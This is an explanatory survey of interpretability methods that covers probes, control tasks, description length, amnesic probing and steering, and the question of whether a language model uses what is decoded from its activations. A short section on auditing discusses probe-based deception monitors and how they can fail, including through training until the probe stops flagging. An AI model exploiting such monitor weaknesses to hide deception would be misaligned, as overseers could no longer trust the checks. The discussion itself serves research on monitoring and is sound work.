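# Decoding Features from Language Models, and Whether the Model Uses What Is Decoded

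## What decoding a feature means, and what using it means

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, which are unlabeled but can all be recorded by anyone with access to the model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, try to turn these numbers into something a person can read, such as a judgment that a statement is true or a list of words the model is likely to write. A procedure that does this is called a decoding method. By late 2026 there are many, from small classifiers called probes to language models that describe another model's internal numbers in plain text.

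A difficulty with all these methods is that they can decode information from the model's activations that the model never uses.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the computation step by step. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention block and a feedforward network, usually called an MLP. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

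An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer and one token position along the way. The usual picture of how activations change from layer to layer comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result. At each position, then, there is a running total, the residual stream, and after layer $\ell$ it equals

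$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs so far. The stream does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and the layers communicate only through it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads working in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with a key vector from every position $j$ up to $i$ to get weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_O W_V h_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head takes from a position and in what form it writes that information to the stream.

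An MLP works on one position at a time. Leaving out constant terms, it adds $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_1$ takes a dot product with the activation, which measures how far the activation points in one particular direction. If the result survives $\sigma$, the matching column of $W_2$ goes into the stream. "Reading", in the field's shorthand, means multiplying the stream by fixed weights, and "writing" means adding a vector to it. (The model also rescales the vector before each read, a step most analyses fold into the weights.)

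Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. So information that layer 5 wrote for layer 6 to use may still be there at layer 30, where a classifier will find it even though no layer reads it any more.

### Features as directions

A feature is a piece of information that activations carry, such as "this text is in French". Looking for it in a single coordinate of the residual stream makes little sense, because one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore usually model a feature as a direction $\phi$, a vector of length one. The dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures roughly how strongly the feature is present, and the whole activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its strength on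 the current input:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i.$$

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a useful approximation for some concepts, not as a law, and list many counterexamples in which models store information in nonlinear or multi-dimensional form. Their definition of a feature also requires causal relevance, whereas much of the literature calls anything decodable a feature. The looser definition is more convenient for asking whether the model uses what has been decoded, because under the stricter one an unused feature cannot exist.

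A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but when $d$ is large it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, with directions that overlap slightly. There is some pressure to do so because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and dozens of MLPs share one stream. The overlap causes interference. Measuring feature 1 by its dot product gives $\alpha_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} \alpha_j\,(\phi_1 \cdot \phi_j)$, which includes a small contribution from every other active feature. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that such neurons can arise without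 it.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A researcher who says that a model has a "truth feature" may mean only that some decoding method can distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. The evidence for this is the method's accuracy on inputs not used in training, compared with a sensible baseline. The baseline matters because classifiers can extract significant information even from networks with random weights, as several studies cited in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) found.

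Decoding accuracy, however high, cannot establish the stronger claim that the model uses the feature. To test that claim, a researcher has to change the feature's value while leaving the rest of the activation alone, then check whether the model's later computation changes as the description predicts. The common ways to change the value are deleting the feature (ablation), adding more of it (steering), and swapping in its value from another input.

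The strongest claim is that the description is correct, meaning that this direction represents truth itself and not something that usually accompanies truth. A successful intervention does not prove this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role, using zebra finches as an example. Suddenly silencing a song region in the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect did not reliably show what the region itself does. Something similar happens in transformers when later components partly compensate for a deleted attention head. Testing a description requires inputs or interventions for which rival descriptions predict different results.

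### A two-number model

A feature can be decodable from a model's activation even if the model doesn't use it. For example, suppose a model's activation has two numbers, $(a, b)$, each either +1 or −1. The model answers "yes" if $b$ is above zero and "no" otherwise, and ignores $a$. Let $a$ record whether a statement is true and $b$ whether it sounds familiar. Suppose also that 500 of 1,000 statements sound familiar, and that $a$ and $b$ agree on 475 of those and 475 of the other 500, which is 95% overall.

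A classifier that sees only $a$, and guesses "yes" whenever $a$ is positive, predicts the model's answer correctly 950 times out of 1,000. Now change the activation and rerun the model:

| Change to the activation | Answers that change, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Set $a$ to 0 | 0 |
| Flip the sign of $a$ | 0 |
| Set $b$ to 0 | 500 |
| Flip the sign of $b$ | 1,000 |

Truth is perfectly recoverable from this model and predicts its answers very well, and the model makes no use of it. (Setting $b$ to zero changes only half the answers because the model says "no" at zero, which it was already saying for the unfamiliar statements. Deletion can understate how much depends on a feature.)

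The example also shows that an intervention can succeed even when the description of the feature is wrong. Suppose the researcher had found the direction $b$ and labelled it "truth". The label fits 95% of the statements, and flipping $b$ turns every "yes" into "no", as one would expect of a truth feature. The mistake shows only on the 50 statements that are true but unfamiliar or false but familiar, where the answer always follows familiarity.

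Trained networks can behave much like this. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly, a task in which every relevant quantity has a known value. Nesting depth could be decoded from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth. On the harder versions of the task, deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. Whether depth appears to be used therefore depends partly on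 where in the network one intervenes.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a transformer that extracts a chosen digit of a number in a given base. The intermediate quantities of the textbook formula could be decoded at plausible places in the network, but causal tests showed that the output depended on other information at those places. Some of the quantities were highly decodable even before training, when the network could not yet have been using them.

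In full-sized language models, the gap between decoding and use varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies how four models represent the relation between a concept and its parent category. Decoding accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. Two Llama models also scored relatively well on a measure of causal influence, but in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions often only weakly influenced the words the model predicted. Decodability and use therefore go together in some models, but this has to be tested in each case.

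### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists debated this question earlier. From the early 2000s they trained classifiers on brain scans to tell what a person was seeing, and many concluded that if a classifier succeeded, the scanned region represented what it decoded. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, called this inference the decoder's dictum and argued that the dictum is false.

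The rationale for the dictum is that a downstream neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so whatever the classifier finds should be available to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy": they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their best example is visual motion. The area V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells encode direction, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one scanning study a classifier reached 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, so ranking regions by decodability would have wrongly placed motion processing in V1. Ritchie and colleagues also think that showing decoded information predicts behaviour is not enough to establish that the brain uses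 it, because a region may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses.

The case for linear decoding is stronger in a transformer than in the brain, because a transformer's layers do read the residual stream by multiplying it by fixed weights, and researchers can record its activations in full instead of through a blurry scan. But a classifier can still use information that the model doesn't, since its weights are fitted to the label and nothing makes them match the weights the layer learned in training. Model researchers can also alter one direction and run the same input again, which neuroscientists mostly can't do.

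Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophical debate into tests for language models. On her account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they can misrepresent it. A good classifier establishes the information, because its average error puts a ceiling on how much uncertainty about the property remains once the activation is known. (In the two-number model, $a$ supplies about 0.71 of the one bit needed to predict the answer.)

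A model uses a property only if some intervention makes that property harder to decode for every plausible classifier, leaves other properties nearly unchanged, and degrades the output "in an expected way". The last condition excludes interventions that hurt performance by changing a different property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If deleting grammatical number moves both probabilities to 50%, the model was using number. If the result is "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, performance has suffered, but the intervention has affected tense instead.

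The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain a model's errors. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. Then correcting only the model's representation of that word's part of speech should raise its estimate that the sentence is grammatical. Not all philosophers accept this criterion, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out. Harding presents the whole scheme as an ideal that experiments only approximate, since nobody can check that an intervention left every other property unchanged.

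### Why an auditor should care

Someone who audits a model by reading its activations hopes to catch what doesn't show in its outputs, especially deception. Barez and colleagues write that a probe can detect deceptive reasoning, but that targeted interventions are needed to find out whether the detection is a false alarm.

An unused correlate may be good enough for a simple alarm as long as the correlation holds, but the correlation can break without any change in the model. If the two-number model moves to a setting where truth and familiarity agree only half the time, the accuracy of a monitor that reads $a$ drops from 95% to 50%, and no one could have predicted the drop from scores on the original test. A repair must change something the model uses. If an auditor deletes $a$, confirms that no classifier can find it any more and declares the model fixed, the model will still give the same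 answers as before.

Reading activations may also not tell an auditor more than reading the transcript would. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, AI agents predicted how a model would behave in altered situations no better with activation-reading tools than with transcripts alone.

Failure to decode a feature can also be misleading. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study of macaques in which classifiers could not decode face identity from brain scans of certain regions, although recordings from single neurons in the same regions showed that identity was strongly represented there. Likewise, an auditor may find no deception in a language model because they used the wrong probe.

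## Classifiers trained on activations

Probes are among the most common ways to decode a feature. Belinkov traces them to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand statements whose truth is known and records the activation $h$ at one layer and one token position, often the last. The model's own weights stay fixed. An optimiser then searches for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

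$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability: 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. With $y = 1$ for true statements and $y = 0$ for false ones, the optimiser minimises

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right],$$

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

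A linear probe takes a single dot product with the activation vector, so it can find only a property that varies along one direction. An MLP probe has one or more hidden layers, so it can also find properties that the model stores nonlinearly.

Next, the researcher tests the probe on statements from outside the training set. This matters because activations have so many dimensions. With 750 training examples of 5,120 numbers each, which is not unusual, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of them, including a random one.

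Researchers usually repeat this at every layer and compare the scores. For example, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, tried to identify the speaker of a recording from the activations of wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers. Accuracy, averaged over speakers, was 70% at layer 3, fell to 46% at layer 6 and reached 94.5% at layer 12. These scores show only where a linear probe can decode speaker identity, which may not be where the model computes it.

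### Random labels as a control

Suppose a probe correctly identifies the part of speech of 97% of words. The activations may well encode part of speech, but they also encode the word itself, and a probe with enough capacity can memorise from its training data that "dog" is a noun. If the probe does this, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents part of speech.

To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. The language model cannot have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These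 are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, and it memorised random tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

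Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

Control tasks also have limits. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, such as truth. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot hold the answers to a random task. Its method, which queries the model through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it less selective than the other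 probes in the study, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite.

### How much information, and how easy to extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole distinction between decoding a property and learning the task. A model computes its activations from the text alone, so the activations $R$ cannot carry more information about a property $T$ than the sentence $S$ does:

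$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

Activations are vectors of real numbers, so two different sentences almost certainly never produce exactly the same ones. If so, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, which therefore contain as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A strong enough probe could reconstruct the sentence and work out the grammar itself. A researcher would learn something about language from that probe's success, but nothing about the model.

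Pimentel and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on the information and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. They tested this on BERT, an early transformer, in eleven languages. BERT's activations yielded more information about part of speech than simple word vectors, which ignore context, in only five of the languages. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most 12%. Some estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory but happens because real probes learn from limited data.

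This argument shows that the activation contains information about anything the text determines. An arbitrarily powerful probe could extract that information, but a later layer of the model does only a fixed and fairly small computation on the activation, so what it can use depends on how accessible the information is. Pimentel and colleagues say that future work should concentrate on ease of extraction, which they leave undefined.

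Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure how hard it is to extract labels from activations. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. This is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.015 bits at $p = 0.99$. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the bits needed to get it to him must also be counted.

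In the version they call the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks of increasing size. The total length is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K - \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 p^{(j-1)}(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ the number of blocks, $B_j$ the set of examples in block $j$, $|B_1|$ the size of the first block, and $p^{(j-1)}$ the probability given by the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$. The total is short if the probe becomes accurate after few examples. Voita and Titov also computed a second version, which charges directly for the complexity of the probe's weights, and the two agreed.

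They applied this to the same tagging task with a large MLP probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description lengths differed much more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On ELMo's initial word vectors, which contain no context, the probe was *more* accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), because a real tag can depend on the sentence and a random one depends only on the word. The real tags still had a shorter description length, 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones.

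If a property is easy to extract from a model's activations, that is some evidence that the model uses it. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which a property's extractability, measured by description length, correlated with the model making predictions consistent with that property. But successful extraction doesn't establish use. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on datasets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, and a probe could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to intervene on the activations. Amnesic probing, for instance, deletes the direction that a probe has found and then continues running the model.

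### When the label coincides with something else

Neither selectivity nor description length protects against a badly chosen dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently (abduction is inference to the best explanation). They took 250 problems of each kind and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. At layer 32 of 40, the probe's accuracy on held-out problems was 100%.

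However, each kind of problem came from a different benchmark, so a probe that only identified the benchmark would also be right every time. The problems also differed in topic and wording, and the abductive ones had a different number of answer options. Sahoo and colleagues therefore used a regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction from the activation. A probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

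Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format accounts for the entire separation, but their test cannot establish this. Each kind of reasoning had its own benchmark, so subtracting whatever predicts the benchmark would also have removed any genuine representation of reasoning. They concede that the subtraction may have removed real signal, and they did not try removing only the option count and the response length. They also added the direction from one kind of reasoning to another while the model retried problems it had got wrong. It solved 40.0% of them, against an average of 31.7% with random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. But there were at most 15 problems, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The safer conclusion is that a design with one benchmark per kind of reasoning, which they say is standard practice, cannot show that a model represents kinds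 of reasoning.

A more informative control holds the confound constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the result. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, which shows that they detect something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for the model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

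### Predicting the activation from the property

Decoding scores for different properties are hard to compare. Shen and colleagues decoded the speaker from wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy and phones (individual speech sounds) with 70.3%, using the best layer for each. These scores don't show that speaker identity makes up more of the activation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels.

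Shen and colleagues address this with an encoding probe, a regression that works in the opposite direction and predicts the activation from a list of properties: the acoustics of the sound, the phone, the speaker, the grammar and the word. To measure what one property contributes, they remove it from the list, fit the regression again and measure the increase in unexplained variance, which is the fraction of the activations' variance that the regression fails to predict. Keeping the other properties in the regression controls for correlations among the properties. For instance, grammatical features still contributed when the regression included the identity of the word, both in BERT and in the speech models.

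In the basic version of wav2vec2, phones contributed more than the speaker did, although the decoding scores suggest the reverse. Shen and colleagues also trained a version to identify speakers. In that version's top layers, an ordinary probe could still decode phones better than a trivial baseline, but removing phonetic features from the regression made almost no difference.

Encoding probes therefore show when a decodable property is only a minor part of the activation. They do not show whether the model uses that property, and Shen and colleagues say that the method is observational. In the two-number model described earlier, multiplying $a$ by ten would make $a$ account for 99% of the variance, but the model still would not use it. Conversely, a layer with large weights can respond strongly to a direction in which activations vary little. The result also depends on how the researcher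 describes each property. When Shen and colleagues compressed their description of words from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to 57% of the original.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Probes can detect information that a model's answer does not reflect. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Earlier work had mostly probed the last token of the prompt or of the response, but they found that the signal is strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUC was 0.85 at the answer token and 0.71 at the last token, while the best measure based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.75. On maths problems the three figures were 0.92,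 0.74 and 0.71. The probe's advantage over output probabilities was smaller with Llama 3 8B on trivia, where the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.79. In some cases the probe picked out the correct answer to a question that the model consistently answered wrongly.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines and tests for hidden knowledge in language models. Given a method of scoring answers, it measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and computing the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations does better on this measure than every score computed from its output probabilities. The researchers took about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the true answer where the model had not produced it. In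 all three models tested, a linear probe ranked the answers better than any of the output scores did. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The gap between the probe and the output scores is not enough to conclude that the model has the answer and does not use it. The probe scores an activation computed after the model has read the question together with a candidate answer. Recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, and the experiment does not show that the activations from which the model generates its answer contain the correct one. The probe also learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, whereas the output scores involve no such training, which may explain some of the gap.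 Where the information is present during generation, it may influence the output but be outweighed by stronger influences. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires an intervention.

Information that reaches the output did not necessarily matter to the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models images of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Linear probes on the residual stream could decode nearly everything about the scene. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they correctly classified the object in question as metal or rubber 84% of the time, and estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.6, against 2.0 for the baseline.

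More surprisingly, much of this information survives in the model's logits, its final scores for the next token. A classifier could infer almost nothing about the object's material from the scores for "Yes" and "No" alone, but it identified the material 71% of the time from the top 70 or so scores. With a longer list, it was nearly as accurate as with the residual stream. Here the material measurably affects the model's output even though it is irrelevant to the question. So whether the model "uses" the material depends on which part of the output is considered.

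### Probes as detectors

A feature the model doesn't use can still be good enough for an alarm, as the two-number model showed, and decoding it can breach someone's privacy. Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered several attributes of an image from the top 20 logits with better-than-chance accuracy. If an outsider can recover details of a user's image this way, those details have leaked whether or not the model uses them. Probes can also improve a model's answers without evidence that the model uses what they decode. Gekhman and colleagues sampled many answers and chose the one their probe ranked highest, which improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's single most likely answer. Barez and colleagues accept probes for finding sensitive information and for flagging cases that need further analysis, but not for judging whether a model is safe.

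All of this depends on the probe working on new data. Orgad and colleagues found that their error detectors transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, but did no better than output probabilities when the skills differed. They infer that models encode several distinct notions of truth. If so, a probe trained on trivia would be a poor monitor for mistakes in reasoning, let alone for deliberate deception.

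A probe with a perfect score can have the same weakness. The reasoning probe of Sahoo and colleagues classified every example correctly, but this doesn't show how it would label a deductive problem written in the style of the inductive benchmark. Testing that requires holding out whole datasets rather than a random share of the examples. Even then, the result applies only to the model that produced the activations. Further training can change how the model stores the information, particularly if developers train the model until the probe stops flagging it, so the probe needs to be tested again after each round of training.

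## Testing use by deleting or adding a feature

The simplest ways to test whether a model uses a decoded feature are to delete the feature or add more of it while the model runs. Both require only the feature's direction, which a probe or a comparison of average activations can supply.

### The two operations

Let $w$ be the feature's direction, a vector of length one. Deletion, or ablation, subtracts all of the feature that the activation $h$ contains, an amount of $w \cdot h$:

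$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

If $h = (10, 5)$ and $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, the amount of the feature is $h \cdot w = 11$, and deleting it gives $h' = (1.2, -1.6)$, whose dot product with $w$ is zero. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change, and the remaining layers run on $h'$.

If the feature averages 6 on ordinary text, an amount of 0 is unusual and may itself act as a signal to the rest of the model. Mean ablation therefore sets the amount to that average instead, which gives $(6, 2)$ here.

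A new probe can sometimes still find the information after one direction is deleted. Researchers then delete a subspace by computing $h' = h - QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds the subspace by training a linear probe, deleting the directions it uses, training another probe on what remains, and repeating until no probe does better than guessing the most common label. LEACE, a later method, computes in one step the smallest change that prevents linear probes from finding the information. Nonlinear probes may still find it after either method.

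Steering adds a vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. The vector $v$ is often the average activation on texts that have some property minus the average on texts that lack it.

After deleting or adding a feature, researchers can check whether the model's answer changes. Probabilities are a more sensitive measure. If the model's confidence in "positive" falls from 90% to 60%, its answer stays the same, but the intervention clearly affected the model. Researchers may compare the log-probabilities of two answers, or compute the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the intervention, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. They also need to check that the model still writes coherent text, since an intervention that makes it produce gibberish also changes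 its answer.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They deleted one property at a time from the last layer's activations and passed the result to the part of the model that predicts the word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

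| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
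| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries easily, but deleting them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion was close to zero ($p = 0.87$). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation in general, but phrase boundaries are a clear example of information that can be decoded from a layer even though the rest of the computation does not need it.

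The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker than the evidence for part of speech. For grammatical relations, INLP deleted 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers, and deleting as many random directions did nearly as much harm. For part of speech, deleting 585 random directions left word accuracy at 56.5%, while the targeted deletion left it at 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the true labels back and retrained its prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had deleted other information along with the relations.

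The negative result for phrase boundaries applies to one layer and one kind of input. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process the boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase ends reduced accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for deleting random directions.

INLP is also rather imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with LEACE and with mean projection, which deletes the directions that separate the labels' average activations. In two of three cases, random deletion damaged predictions more than INLP did, so the test gave no evidence that the models used the feature. This did not happen with the two more precise methods, and the models also recovered better than after INLP when given the true labels.

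### Did the deletion work?

An intervention can fail by leaving some of the feature behind or by destroying something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both failures with validation probes, which they train on data not used for the probes that guide the intervention.

Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target. After a perfect deletion, a validation probe should consider all $k$ possible values equally likely, so

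$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d(\hat{P}, U),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probe's prediction, $U$ gives every value the same probability, and $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If a probe still gives "singular" a probability of 70% after the deletion of grammatical number, then $d = 0.2$ and completeness is 0.6. Selectivity here means something different from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. It compares a validation probe's predictions for some *other* property before and after the intervention, and equals 1 if they do not change.

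Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The interventions were meant to change the number of the subject without affecting the number of the noun just before the blank. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity at its best setting. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes the activation across their boundaries, so that singular becomes plural. It scored 1.00 and 0.72. At most settings it also reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero, so BERT chose the wrong verb form nearly every time. Someone who tried only an incomplete deletion could easily have underestimated how much BERT depends on number.

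Deletion's low completeness scores may partly result from how completeness is measured. Every English subject has some grammatical number, so no sentence produces an activation without number, and the validation probes were never trained on one. Canby and colleagues think this explains the poor scores more than any flaw in INLP does. Activations that an intervention produces but ordinary input would not are called off-distribution. Avoiding them is one reason to swap in values from real inputs instead of deleting the feature.

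No method was reliable in every layer of BERT. Nonlinear edits did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The same measures also work on larger models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied them to Llama 3 8B, where its own editing method reached perfect completeness.

### Why deletion and steering can disagree

Deleting a feature in one place can fail to show that the model uses it, even if the deletion removes it completely there. Suppose the two-number model from earlier kept its familiarity value $b$ at two token positions and answered "yes" whenever the two copies added up to more than zero. Deleting either copy would change no answers, because the other has the same sign. A researcher would have to delete both to see that the model uses $b$.

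Later layers can also compensate for the deletion. One of them may write the feature back into the residual stream, or a backup mechanism may take over. Prakash and colleagues, cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found "hydra" features for refusal, which stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed. Deleting the direction at every layer prevents later layers from restoring it, but they can still use a different direction, and other information is more likely to be damaged.

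Steering can lead to the opposite mistake, because it can change the output through a direction that the model does not normally rely on. In the original two-number model, the output depends on $b$ and not on $a$. The direction $v = (0.98, 0.20)$ lies almost entirely along $a$, but steering with $\alpha = 6$ still turns every "no" into "yes" because it raises $b$ from −1 to 0.2. A researcher who thought that $v$ meant "truth" would see the expected result.

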